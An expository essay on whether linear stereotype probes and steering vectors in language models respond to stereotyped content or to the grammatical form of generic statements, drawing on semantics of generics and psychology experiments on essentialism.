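# Do stereotype probes detect stereotyping or the grammatical form of generic statements?

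## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A stereotype probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the text the model is processing expresses a stereotype. Researchers build these probes from labelled example sentences. They use similar examples to build steering vectors, which push a model's output towards or away from a trait while it runs. Many negative stereotypes are generic statements, which are generalisations about a kind with no word for how many members they cover. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (2023) gives the example "Scots are drunkards". If the stereotyped examples in a training set are mostly generics and the harmless ones mostly are not, a probe can score well by detecting generalisation, whatever the sentence is about.

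An invented group makes the problem easier to see, since neither readers nor language models have prior associations with it. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) made up several names that sound like those of peoples, including "craguils". Here are four sentences about Craguils.

| | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|
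| **Stereotyped content** | Craguils are thieves. | That Craguil stole a bag. |
| **Harmless content** | Craguils live in valleys. | That Craguil bought a bag. |

A stereotype probe should surely flag "Craguils are thieves" and not "That Craguil bought a bag". The other two sentences are harder to judge than they look.

"Craguils live in valleys" is an ordinary claim about geography, of a kind common in travel guides. *Not What, But How* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model judge checks responses for a group label, a grammatical form such as the bare plural (a plural noun with no article or quantifier), and an enduring characteristic ascribed to the whole group. The valley sentence plausibly meets all three criteria. That is not a fault in the audit, which is meant to detect generalising language, but a probe that flagged the same sentences would be misnamed if it were called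 a stereotype probe.

"That Craguil stole a bag" may just report a theft. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) uses a sociolinguistic framework that ranks statements by level. Statements about one person's behaviour in one situation are at the lowest level, those about one person's lasting traits are higher, and those about a whole group's lasting traits are at the highest. According to the framework, people pass on stereotypes mainly through statements at the highest level, but reports at the lowest level accumulate and help to form them. There is therefore some reason to flag the sentence about the bag, and how strong that reason is depends on what the probe is for.

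Suppose someone trains a probe with sentences like "Craguils are thieves" as positive examples and sentences like "That Craguil bought a bag" as negative ones. The two sets differ in both content and form, so a probe can sort them perfectly by detecting either accusations of crime or general claims. Testing on new sentences of the same two kinds won't show which one the probe learned to detect, because those sentences differ in the same two ways. This dataset has a form confound, meaning a difference in sentence form that correlates with the label, so that a probe can use it in place of the concept.

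### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes, for each token, a vector that is often several thousand numbers long. That vector is the activation, written h. A linear probe turns it into a single score:

score = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b raises or lowers the total. Training adjusts w and b until positive examples score high and negative ones score low. The user then picks a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, call linear probing the standard instrument for detecting social bias in a model's hidden representations. But the formula is not specific to meaning,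 and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains the same kind of classifier on grammaticality.

A model produces one activation per token at each layer, so anyone building a probe has to choose which to use. The grammaticality probe uses the activation at the last token, usually a full stop, which contains information about earlier words only if the model has carried it forward. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over the whole sequence, so every word, even a small one like "that", contributes directly to the score.

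A simpler way to get a direction is the difference of means:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over the positive examples and μ₋ is the average over the negative ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this direction to classify statements as true or false, with d·h as the score. Subtracting the averages cancels random differences between the two sets but keeps systematic ones, including differences in sentence form. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) generates only 50 positive and 50 negative samples per concept, few enough that all the samples in a set could share one habit of phrasing.

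Either direction can serve as a steering vector v. The usual operation adds it to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets how strongly the vector is added. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies an unsafe persona this way, adding the vector at every token position with λ between 1 and 8. Researchers can suppress a trait by subtracting the vector, or by deleting the part of each activation that lies along it, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Bias Scores*.

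A probe can detect a property accurately without showing how best to change it. Marks and Tegmark found that in the larger models, difference-of-means directions and trained probes were about equally good at classifying statements as true or false, but shifting activations along the difference of means usually had more effect on which statements the model treated as true. In three multilingual models, Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that their stereotype probes worked best in the middle layers, while the estimated influence on the output peaked at the last layer, which was deeper by 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth.

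The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which Hai and Li write as P(S₊ > S₋). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If two positive examples score 2.1 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.9 and −1.0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

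An AUROC depends on both the probe and the test set. Hai and Li got values near 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where the pronoun alone determines the label. The values fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 when only a fraction of the sentences contained a demographic marker.

We can put the problem with the Craguil probe in numbers if we assume, for simplicity, that theft content adds a fixed vector c to the activation and generic form adds a fixed vector g, perpendicular to c. The difference of means between "Craguils are thieves" and "That Craguil bought a bag" is then c + g. The table gives each sentence's score along that direction, relative to the harmless specific sentence, for two possible models.

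| Sentence | Form dominates (length of c = 1, of g = 2) | Content dominates (length of c = 2, of g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Craguils are thieves. | 5 | 5 |
| That Craguil stole a bag. | 1 | 4 |
| Craguils live in valleys. | 4 | 1 |
| That Craguil bought a bag. | 0 | 0 |

On the sentences used for training, both models give 5 against 0 and an AUROC of 1.0. Only the stolen bag and valleys examples show that one probe responds mostly to form and the other mostly to content. In real activations, content and form may interact and their directions may overlap, but this doesn't make the training contrast any more informative.

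### What the tools are for

Safety teams use probes mainly as cheap monitors. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added expense. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to a language model lowered the error rate further. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

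Researchers use steering vectors to audit models and to mitigate bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) extracts directions for gender and race and applies them at a range of strengths while a model makes decisions, to see how much the decisions change. Li and colleagues study debiasing with a stereotype direction.

A tool that had learned genericity would fail differently in each of these jobs. As a monitor, it would flag generic statements about valleys and miss hostile stories about individual Craguils. As a debiasing vector, it might make a model generalise less about everything, including birds and bridges, and the drop in stereotyped sentences would look like success.

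### Three things that "form" can mean

So far "form" has covered three different things: particular words, a grammatical construction, and the scope of a claim.

The crudest cues a probe could use are particular words. Both specific sentences about Craguils contain "that" and neither generic sentence does, so a probe could separate the training examples by traces of this word. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious requests had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

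Sentences with no words in common can share a grammatical construction. "Craguils are thieves" and "Bridges need paint", for example, both have a bare plural subject and a present-tense verb. A probe that picked up this pattern would also work on new topics, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had found something deeper than grammar.

Scope is how many members of the group a claim covers. It often changes with the construction, but either can change without the other.

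| Sentence | Bare plural subject? | Claim about the kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Craguils live in valleys. | yes | yes |
| The Craguil lives in valleys. | no | yes |
| Craguils are waiting outside. | yes | no |
| That Craguil is waiting outside. | no | no |

A sentence with a bare plural subject is not always generic. "Craguils are waiting outside", for example, is about a few Craguils at one moment. The pipeline behind *MGen* (2025), a collection of naturally occurring generics, therefore selects bare plurals by grammar first and then needs a second classifier to remove the non-generic ones. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the linguistic reason, which is that in generics that characterise a kind, genericity is a feature of the whole sentence. Scope is thus part of what a sentence means, whereas words and constructions are surface properties.

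A probe might respond to any of the three, and some would be worse than others. A probe that relies on the word "that" would be a poor stereotype detector. One that responds to scope at least detects something that the framework used by Görge and colleagues counts towards stereotyping, though whether it should count depends on what stereotypes are. Models also seem to represent scope, so a probe could detect it. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) reports that models represent generics separately from statements with "all" and "some", in a way that surface differences do not fully explain, but it does not establish that these representations affect the models' behaviour.

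### Minimal pairs, and how direct the evidence is

The standard way to avoid confounds is to use a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one chosen respect. Stereotype research often uses such pairs, usually varying the group. *AmchiBias* (2026), a dataset on identity groups in Goa, changes only the words that mark identity. Grammatical form can't confound these comparisons because both sentences have the same grammar. The worry about genericity applies to datasets that compare stereotypes with some other kind of text.

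Matching the grammar does not remove every confound. Tumurchuluun and colleagues appended either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to the same story and question. Their probes had average macro-F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 0.85 to 0.90, compared with roughly 0.5 for control probes with shuffled labels. But the stories contained evidence against the stereotyped answer, so a probe could have separated the two by detecting wrong answers rather than stereotypes.

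Nor can a pair that swaps the group show whether a probe depends on generic form. That takes a pair with constant content and varying form, such as "Craguils are thieves" and "That Craguil is a thief". (The stolen bag is a looser match, because it also turns a lasting trait into a single past event.)

Searches of the preprint literature up to November 2026 found no study that varies generic form and stereotype content independently and tests a probe on the resulting sentences. The claim that stereotype probes may detect generic form is therefore an inference from work on generics, on how models represent them, and on probes for other properties.

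The study with the closest design is by Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues. They wrote 504 negative and positive sentences about real and invented groups, naming each group in three ways, such as "craguils", "craguil people" and "people who are craguil". They then measured whether putting "all", "most" or "some" in front made the rest of the sentence most probable under a model. It was usually "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. However, all the sentences are generalisations, so the study doesn't compare them with statements about individuals, and it doesn't use a probe.

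Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, do use a crossed design, but they cross the group with the attribute. Their results show why one pair is too few. A Llama model assigned a higher probability to both "good at math" and "bad at math" after "Girls" than after "Boys", so the "good at math" pair alone would have suggested a bias in favour of girls. Between 17 and 30 per cent of the stereotypes they tested produced contradictions of this kind. They measured the probabilities that models assign to text, not activations.

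Li and colleagues come closest to showing that a stereotype vector encodes something other than stereotyping, though the confound they found was not genericity. They took the mean activation difference between stereotyped and other answers on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, and removed that direction from a Qwen model. The bias score fell in all 11 categories on questions where the right answer is "unknown", but in only 8 on questions with a definite answer. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model declining to choose anyone, and the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that would have shifted the model's preference between groups. On a Llama model, the same method did reduce the preference in all six categories tested, with hardly any change in how often the model answered.

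## What generic sentences claim and how they differ from quantified ones

The Craguil examples showed that a bare plural can be specific ("Mosquitoes are torturing me") and that a generic need not use a bare plural ("A goldfish has a bad memory"). Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, make the general point that a listener cannot tell from grammar alone whether a sentence generalises.

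Sorting sentences into generic and specific therefore takes tests of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* describes two. One is to replace the subject with a broader term. If tigers are on the lawn, then animals are on the lawn, so that sentence is about particular tigers. But tigers are striped and animals in general are not, so "Tigers are striped" is generic. The other test is to insert "usually". "Tigers are usually striped" means nearly the same as the original, while "Tigers are usually on the lawn" is a quite different claim. (For "Mosquitoes carry malaria", "sometimes" works better.)

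Some general sentences, such as "Horses are extinct", are about the kind itself. No single horse can be extinct or widespread, and Carlson (1977) noted that neither "all" nor "most" would be appropriate in that sentence. Linguists call this reference to kinds and contrast it with characterising generics such as "Tigers are striped", which generalise over a kind's members. "Craguils are thieves" is a characterising generic, but "Craguils are widespread" refers to the kind. Because the second sentence has no counterpart about one Craguil, it cannot go into a crossed design. From here on, "generic" means a characterising generic.

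Carlson also proposed that the predicate determines how people read a bare plural. Lasting properties, such as being intelligent, give generic readings, and temporary ones, such as being drunk, give specific readings. The rule works less well for singular subjects. "Famous semanticists sing German arias in the shower" is a generalisation, but "A famous semanticist sings German arias in the shower" seems to describe one person. Other singulars, such as "A madrigal is popular", are odd. One explanation in the encyclopedia is that a generic with "a" needs a property somehow essential to the kind. If so, rewriting "Craguils are thieves" as "A Craguil is a thief" may strengthen the claim as well as change the grammar.

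In ordinary text too, a bare plural is weak evidence that a sentence is generic. The pipeline behind *MGen* found 14.3 million unquantified sentences with the right grammar for a generic, and its classifier kept 3.2 million of them, or 22 per cent, as generics. Some of the rejected sentences were garbled, and the cut-off was strict, so the true share may be higher. The generics it kept averaged nearly 17 words, whereas textbook examples usually have fewer than five. The most common content word in the kept generics was "people", which wasn't among the top 50 in a sample of the documents they came from.

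### Exceptions, and four kinds of generic

People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although fewer than 1 per cent of mosquitoes do. They accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes, since only adult males have them. No fixed percentage can explain both judgements. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, distinguish four kinds of generic.

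| Kind of generic | Example | Members with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-definitional | Beetles are insects. | All |
| Majority | Ravens are black. | Most |
| Minority | Ducks lay eggs. | A minority, but the property is characteristic of the kind |
| Striking | Mosquitoes carry malaria. | Often very few, but the property is dangerous or appalling |

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues applied the quantifier test they used on stereotypes to 970 generics from web pages and Reddit. "Some" fitted best for about 18 per cent, including "Plastics bind heavy metals". They take these to be the minority and striking generics, so such generics are not rare. The estimate is rough because it rests on a model's probabilities rather than real-world counts.

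"Craguils are thieves" could be a striking generic, in which case someone might accept it while believing that few Craguils steal. The encyclopedia reports experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman in which people accepted generics about invented animals at prevalences of 50, 30 or even 10 per cent, particularly when the property was dangerous or characteristic. When participants instead read the generic and estimated the prevalence, they often answered 100 per cent. A newer study by Hermans and colleagues, cited in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seems to confine the effect of danger to intermediate prevalences.

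### What could the missing quantifier mean?

Most linguists think a generic contains a quantifier that nobody pronounces, called Gen. On the version that Krifka and colleagues set out in 1995, which *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* adopts, "Ravens are black" has this structure:

Gen x [raven(x)] [black(x)]

The first bracket picks out the things under discussion, and the second gives the property. Gen relates the two, as "usually" would. Carlson first proposed a simpler operator that applied to the predicate alone, but he gave it up because it could not capture certain ambiguities. For example, "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that the area produces typhoons. With two brackets, the sentence can be divided differently for each reading.

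This still leaves open what Gen means. According to one family of theories, "Ravens are black" is true if every raven would be black in the most normal circumstances for it. That allows for albino ravens, but it doesn't explain why "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, since a normal mosquito doesn't carry it. "Ducks lay eggs" is also a problem, because normal male ducks don't lay eggs. Defenders can say that the sentence is only about female ducks, but then "Ducks are female" should be true for the same reason. Carlson doubted that Gen was a quantifier at all, because "Tigers are striped" doesn't answer the question of how many tigers are striped.

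The linguist Ariel Cohen explains generics with probabilities instead of normality, and says they can be true in two ways. "Tigers are striped" is true because a random tiger is more likely than not to be striped. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true because a random mosquito is more likely to carry it than a random insect is. Cohen also requires the condition to hold in every salient subgroup, which rules out "Bees are sterile" because queens are not sterile, though most bees are. But people don't seem to follow that rule. In an experiment described in the encyclopedia, adults readily accepted generics about properties found in only one such subgroup.

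The comparison with other kinds also makes generics true too easily. Bernhard Nickel imagines that a larger share of Dutch sailors than of German or French sailors are excellent, but that most Dutch sailors are terrible. On Cohen's account, "Dutchmen are good sailors" would then be true, though it seems false. By the same reasoning, "Craguils are thieves" would be true if 2 per cent of Craguils stole and 1 per cent of their neighbours did, provided the difference held in every salient subgroup, but a defender of the Craguils would surely reject that conclusion.

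Leslie argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, not claims about numbers. This default favours properties that are characteristic, distinctive or striking. It also matters whether the exceptions merely lack the property or have a different one instead. A tick without Lyme disease merely lacks something, but a book that isn't a paperback is a hardback, so accepting "Books are paperbacks" feels like overlooking the hardbacks. Children understand generics by about 30 months, and both children and adults often recall quantified statements as generics but rarely the reverse. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* notes that no known language has a dedicated marker for genericity. Leslie's theory would also explain this, because speakers don't need to signal a default.

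This approach is vague. Rothermund and Deutsch (2025) favour it in *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, but concede that it lacks precise assumptions about how the mind stores and retrieves links between categories and attributes. People can also accept a sentence that isn't true. The philosopher Rachel Sterken argues that people mistakenly accept some striking generics because of a cognitive bias.

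On Sterken's own account, the meaning of Gen depends on context. When parents are teaching a child what cats are, "Cats are black" seems true only if all cats are black. When a teacher asks what colours cats come in, a pupil can correctly answer with the same sentence even if only some cats are black. Critics reply that this makes generics too flexible, since "Ravens are white" seems false whatever the speaker intends. *Generics and Context* provides some evidence of stability. Polish participants judged true generics in encyclopaedic passages that were either neutral or stressed the exceptions. Acceptance of plural generics was highly stable, and acceptance of singular ones fell slightly. But drawing attention to exceptions is a milder change than asking a different question, so these results don't refute Sterken's cat example.

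Tessler and Goodman return to numbers, but make the cut-off uncertain. Write p for the prevalence, meaning the chance that a member of the kind has the property. "Some" then requires p > 0 and "most" requires p > 0.5. A generic requires p > θ, where the listener doesn't know the threshold θ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On hearing a generic, the listener updates like this:

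L(p, θ | generic) ∝ P(θ) · P(p) if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

P(p) is the probability the listener assigned to each prevalence p beforehand, based on how common the property is in comparable kinds. Summing over all the thresholds multiplies this prior probability by p itself, which shifts probability from low prevalences to high ones. A listener who initially considered every prevalence equally likely would end up with an average estimate of two thirds.

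A simplified example shows how the model distinguishes "Robins lay eggs" from "Robins are female". Suppose that in 60 per cent of animal kinds no member lays eggs, and in the other 40 per cent half of them do. "Robins lay eggs" rules out zero, so the probability the listener assigns to the correct figure, one half, rises from 0.4 to 1. But about half the members of almost every animal kind are female, so the listener learns nothing new from "Robins are female". Tessler and Goodman treat agreeing with a generic as a choice between saying it and staying silent, and the speaker is more likely to choose the more informative option. In the simplest setting of the model, the speaker would choose "Robins lay eggs" with probability 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 0.71, and "Robins are female" with probability 0.5.

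According to the encyclopedia, this model predicts people's endorsements very accurately. But a threshold on prevalence does not by itself explain why people who accept both "Tigers are striped" and "Mosquitoes carry malaria" agree that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger, yet deny that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, also object that such models suit generics about typical features and stereotypes better than other types, though this is less of a drawback for someone studying stereotypes. A more practical limit is that the analysis starts once the listener has recognised a sentence as a generalisation, so it cannot help to find the generics in a dataset.

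### Prevalence and cue validity in people's ratings

Ryu and colleagues tested how far two probabilities explain which generics people accept. They recruited 456 people in the United States and used 84 generics. One group rated how acceptable each sentence was, from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). Call the average A. A separate group rated one of two other quantities:

- Prevalence, P, from 0 to 100. For "Ducks lay eggs", participants judged how likely a duck they came across would be to lay eggs.
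- Cue validity, C, from −3 to +3. Participants judged how likely a bird that lays eggs would be to be a duck. A high value means that the property singles out the kind from similar kinds.

For the 64 sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind, a regression gave this equation:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

With P = 10 and C = 2, the sum is −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.32 − 0.20 = 0.71. Other values give the following.

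| | C = 2 | C = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 10 | 0.71 | −2.47 |
| P = 90 | 2.31 | 1.53 |

Because the last term is negative, each factor matters less when the other is high. Raising C from −1 to 2 adds 3.18 points when the property is rare and only 0.78 when it is common. The equation implies that someone who thinks few Craguils steal may still mildly accept "Craguils are thieves" if they also think a thief in the area is likely to be a Craguil.

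The other 20 sentences place one category within another, such as "Dogs are mammals", and for those prevalence was enough. Ryu and colleagues counted "Americans are brunettes" as a feature sentence, so "Craguils are thieves" is presumably one too.

The equation is not reliable for predicting the acceptability of single sentences. Abassy and colleagues refitted it from the published ratings and recovered the coefficients, but found that prevalence and cue validity explain only 55 per cent of the variance in acceptability for these items. The last coefficient is also rounded, so it could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which at P = 90 and C = 2 changes the result by up to 0.9 in either direction. Applying the equation to some of the published ratings shows where it goes wrong.

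| Sentence | P | C | A from the equation | A from participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria. | 24 | 2.26 | 1.22 | 2.26 |
| Lions have manes. | 60 | 2.23 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Lions are male. | 68 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| Canadians are right-handed. | 72 | −0.29 | 0.95 | −0.87 |
| Engineers are male. | 69 | 0.38 | 1.14 | −1.29 |

"Lions are male", which theorists treat as plainly unacceptable, averaged 0.23, close to "not sure". "Books are paperbacks", a standard example of a false generic, scored 0.97. Researchers who need sentences that people clearly reject should collect ratings rather than rely on textbook examples.

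The largest misses in the table are about people, as are all four feature sentences that participants rejected despite a prevalence above 60. Ryu and colleagues suggest that counterexamples come to mind more easily when a sentence is about people, or that participants were reluctant to endorse a stereotype. The study had too few such sentences to decide between these explanations. Participants did accept "Preschoolers cannot vote" (2.36), so they were willing to make some generalisations about people. But a low rating for a stereotype may partly reflect what raters are willing to admit.

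These are correlations, so they do not show that being distinctive makes a property easier to generalise. Rothermund and Deutsch tested that directly in three experiments with 219 to 249 participants each. Participants read about eight members of one invented kind, usually human-like sea creatures, then eight of another. Some attributes occurred in both kinds and others in only one, at rates of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Participants then judged generics such as "Neptunians are creative".

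Participants accepted generics about distinctive attributes more often, but only for the kind they had met second. For the kind they had met first, distinctiveness made no significant difference in one experiment and lowered acceptance in the other two. Rothermund and Deutsch explain that learners can notice what distinguishes a kind only when they already have another to compare it with. This is a problem for theories like Cohen's, because a rule of meaning should not depend on the order in which someone learned about two kinds. Rothermund and Deutsch expect the same asymmetry with human groups. People usually learn about their own group or the majority first, which would make generics about the distinctive traits of minorities easier to accept. The experiments did not test real groups, and half the participants in one of them read about stones, with the same result.

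Acceptance also depended on the task. In the first two experiments, over 60 per cent of participants accepted generics even when only two of the eight members had the attribute. Acceptance was markedly lower in the third, where participants were asked before each judgement whether they remembered any member with the attribute.

### Why adding "all" or "some" changes more than form

Putting a quantifier in front of a generic sentence can change whether it is true, and the effect differs between properties. This is a problem for using the quantified sentence as a control for the generic, which is an obvious choice.

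| Property | Bare plural | With "all" | With "most" | With "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles: being insects | accepted | true | true | true, but odd |
| Ducks: laying eggs | accepted | false | false | true |
| Mosquitoes: carrying malaria | accepted | false | false | true |
| Canadians: being right-handed | rejected | false | true | true |

People don't always take "all" literally. Adults tend to accept "All ducks lay eggs" even though they know that male ducks do not. This is called generic overgeneralisation. Leslie and others explain it as a lapse into the default, in which people judge the "all" sentence as if it were the generic. Rothermund and Deutsch cite an experiment in which time pressure had this effect. According to the encyclopedia, participants do not seem to have been thinking of all species of duck. Other researchers suspect that people take "all ducks" to mean only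 those that could lay eggs. Whichever explanation is right, a rater's acceptance of an "all" sentence is poor evidence that the sentence is true, or that the rater understood it as a claim without exceptions.

Quantified generalisations are hard to collect from real text because many sentences with quantifiers are about a limited set, such as all the tigers in one cage. When *MGen*'s classifier scored candidate sentences with the quantifier removed, it kept 52 per cent of those with "most" as generalisations but only 16 per cent of those with "all".

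Truth or plausibility could become a new confound for a stereotype probe, since probes can also detect truth, as Marks and Tegmark's did. A probe that scores "Craguils are thieves" above "Some Craguils are thieves" may be responding to the missing quantifier, to the harsher claim, or to the fact that the "some" version is much more likely to be true. Inventing the group removes any known facts about it but doesn't solve this problem, because "some" is easier to satisfy than "all" for any group.

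Averaging over many pairs will not cancel the effect either, since "some" never makes a claim harder to satisfy than "all". A control set with quantifiers therefore needs separate ratings of truth and plausibility for every version of every sentence. It should also include some sentences whose truth value stays the same when the quantifier is added, such as "Beetles are insects" and "All beetles are insects", so that a change in the probe's score on them cannot come from a change in truth.

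## Deciding whether generic form is part of stereotyping

A probe that scores "Craguils are thieves" above "That Craguil is a thief" may be confounded by grammatical form, or it may be working correctly, depending on what counts as stereotyping. Three definitions are in use, and they differ on which of the four Craguil sentences that introduced the problem count as stereotyping.

Under the content definition, stereotyping means linking a group with a trait that people stereotypically attribute to it, whatever the wording. This fits the usual meaning of "stereotype" in psychology. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) describes a stereotype as a mental representation of a social category, consisting of beliefs about its likely behaviour, features and traits. People can convey such a belief with a generic, an anecdote or a joke. BBQ, the question-answering test that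 Li and colleagues used, follows this definition in practice, since a stereotyped answer picks out one person in a story rather than making a general claim about a group.

Under the generalisation definition, a speaker stereotypes by making a general claim about a group, whether or not the claim is insulting. The audit in *Not What, But How* comes close to this definition, because none of its three criteria involves harm.

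The conjunction definition requires a group, a trait and a generalisation together. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to label hate speech. Its annotators look for an identifiable group, an attribute assigned to it, and a generalisation beyond one individual. Taken literally, this version covers "Craguils live in valleys", because living in valleys is an attribute. This doesn't matter in their dataset, because every message is hate speech and the trait categories are ones like "Moral and Criminal Threat". For ordinary text, the definition needs a list of the traits that count. In the table, this list is assumed to include thieving but not living in valleys.

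| Sentence | Content | Generalisation | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craguils are thieves. | flag | flag | flag |
| That Craguil stole a bag. | flag | don't flag | don't flag |
| Craguils live in valleys. | don't flag | flag | don't flag |
| That Craguil bought a bag. | don't flag | don't flag | don't flag |

Nobody holds stereotypes about Craguils, so anyone who applies the content definition to them has to stipulate that thieving is the stereotype. The probe should then respond to the pairing of Craguils with theft. If it gave "That tourist stole a bag" the same score, it would be detecting mentions of crime instead of that pairing.

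The definition of stereotyping determines what counts as a confound. Scope is a confound under the content definition but the target under the generalisation definition, so a probe that responds to accusations of crime is confounded under the latter. A probe that relies on scope or content alone is wrong under the conjunction definition. Particular words and constructions are confounds under every definition, because they can change while the scope of the claim stays the same.

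### Do people infer too much from generics?

One reason to count generic form as part of the harm is that people seem to accept generics on weak evidence and then draw strong conclusions from them. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports averages from a 2010 experiment on invented animals by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman. Participants who read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" estimated, on average, that about 95 per cent of the animals had the trait, while others accepted such generics as true at an average prevalence of about 70 per cent. For statements with "most", the two averages were about equal.

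If generics about people work the same way, someone who has met a few thieving Craguils could say "Craguils are thieves" in good faith and leave a listener believing that nearly all of them steal. Cella and colleagues tested this with 213 American adults, who read about either invented groups of people or invented animals. The gap was as large for people as for animals. In a separate study without generics, participants expected more variation within groups of people than within kinds of animal, so the generics seem to have overridden that expectation.

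The 70 per cent figure is misleading, though. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal point out in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that averaging the prevalences a person accepts does not give the lowest one they would accept. The 2010 experiment used prevalences of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Someone who accepted a statement at every level would average 50, although 10 was enough. Someone who took "most" to mean "more than half" would accept it at 70 and 90 and average 80, which makes the requirement for "most" look much stricter than it is.

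Reuter and colleagues asked some participants for the minimum percentage that would make a statement true, and others for the percentage they would infer from it. In the first experiment, with 114 participants, the inferred percentage for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" was about 10 points higher than the minimum. The difference for generics was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which had 104 participants and used dangerous properties, generics and quantified statements all showed the gap, and its size did not differ significantly between them.

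The gap therefore also occurs with "most". Participants gave higher percentages for generics than for "most" on both questions, which suggests that a bare plural makes a stronger claim. But rewriting "Craguils are thieves" as "Most Craguils are thieves" would probably not stop listeners from inferring more than the speaker's evidence supports. A probe meant to track this harm should respond to both sentences. The experiments used only animals, and asking for a minimum may make people more literal than they are in conversation, so the size of the gap in ordinary talk about people is uncertain.

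### Do generics make people believe in essences?

Generics may also change how people think about a group as a whole. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews experiments on essentialism, including a 2012 study by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek. Participants learn about an invented group, often called Zarpies. In one version, a 16-page picture book shows one Zarpie per page, each with a new feature. Some children hear "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" and others hear "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". They then say whether Zarpies inherit such features, whether other Zarpies share them, and whether a Zarpie could be different.

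Children who heard generics gave more essentialist answers. Adults showed the effect too, and it lasted for at least several days. This is the most direct evidence that the generic form itself does some harm, since only the wording differed between the groups and most of the features were innocuous, such as loving to eat flowers. It gives some support to the generalisation definition, because "Craguils live in valleys" could likewise encourage people to think of Craguils as a fundamentally different sort of person.

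In another experiment that Rhodes and colleagues describe, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it, an explanation that ought to have discouraged essentialism. The generic version still led to more essentialist answers than the same explanation about one Zarpie. In family conversations, parents who use proportionally more generics about gender have children with more essentialist beliefs about gender, even when researchers count only generics that go against stereotypes, like "Girls play football". This evidence is similar but weaker, because these parents may differ from others in many other ways.

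Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, dispute the step from generics to essences. They told 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented group called Vawnsies. Half the children heard biological generics, such as "Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk", and half heard cultural ones, such as "Vawnsies believe that fish talk to God". The children then answered two kinds of question:

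- Does this person have freckles on her feet because she's a Vawnsie? Children said yes to questions like this 87 per cent of the time, and the rate was high for both biological and cultural features.
- If an American woman raises a Vawnsie's baby, will the child have the Vawnsie features? Here 65 per cent of answers were yes for biological features, but only 27 per cent for cultural ones.

Children aged four and five did not distinguish between the two types of feature, but they did not assume that the features were inborn either. They said that the baby would have the features in only 38 per cent of their answers. Generics thus made Vawnsies seem like a real kind of person, and from about the age of six, whether children thought the features were inborn depended on the content.

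However, every child learned about Vawnsies through generics, so the study shows that content matters within generics, not that a specific statement would have had the same effect as a generic. Rhodes and colleagues also argue that essentialism has separable parts, such as belief in sharp boundaries between groups and belief in a biological cause, so a negative result on one does not rule out the others. Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021) were more sceptical. In *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but Not Essentializing*, they found that generics and wording that implies a high proportion both led people to generalise about new social groups without essentialising them.

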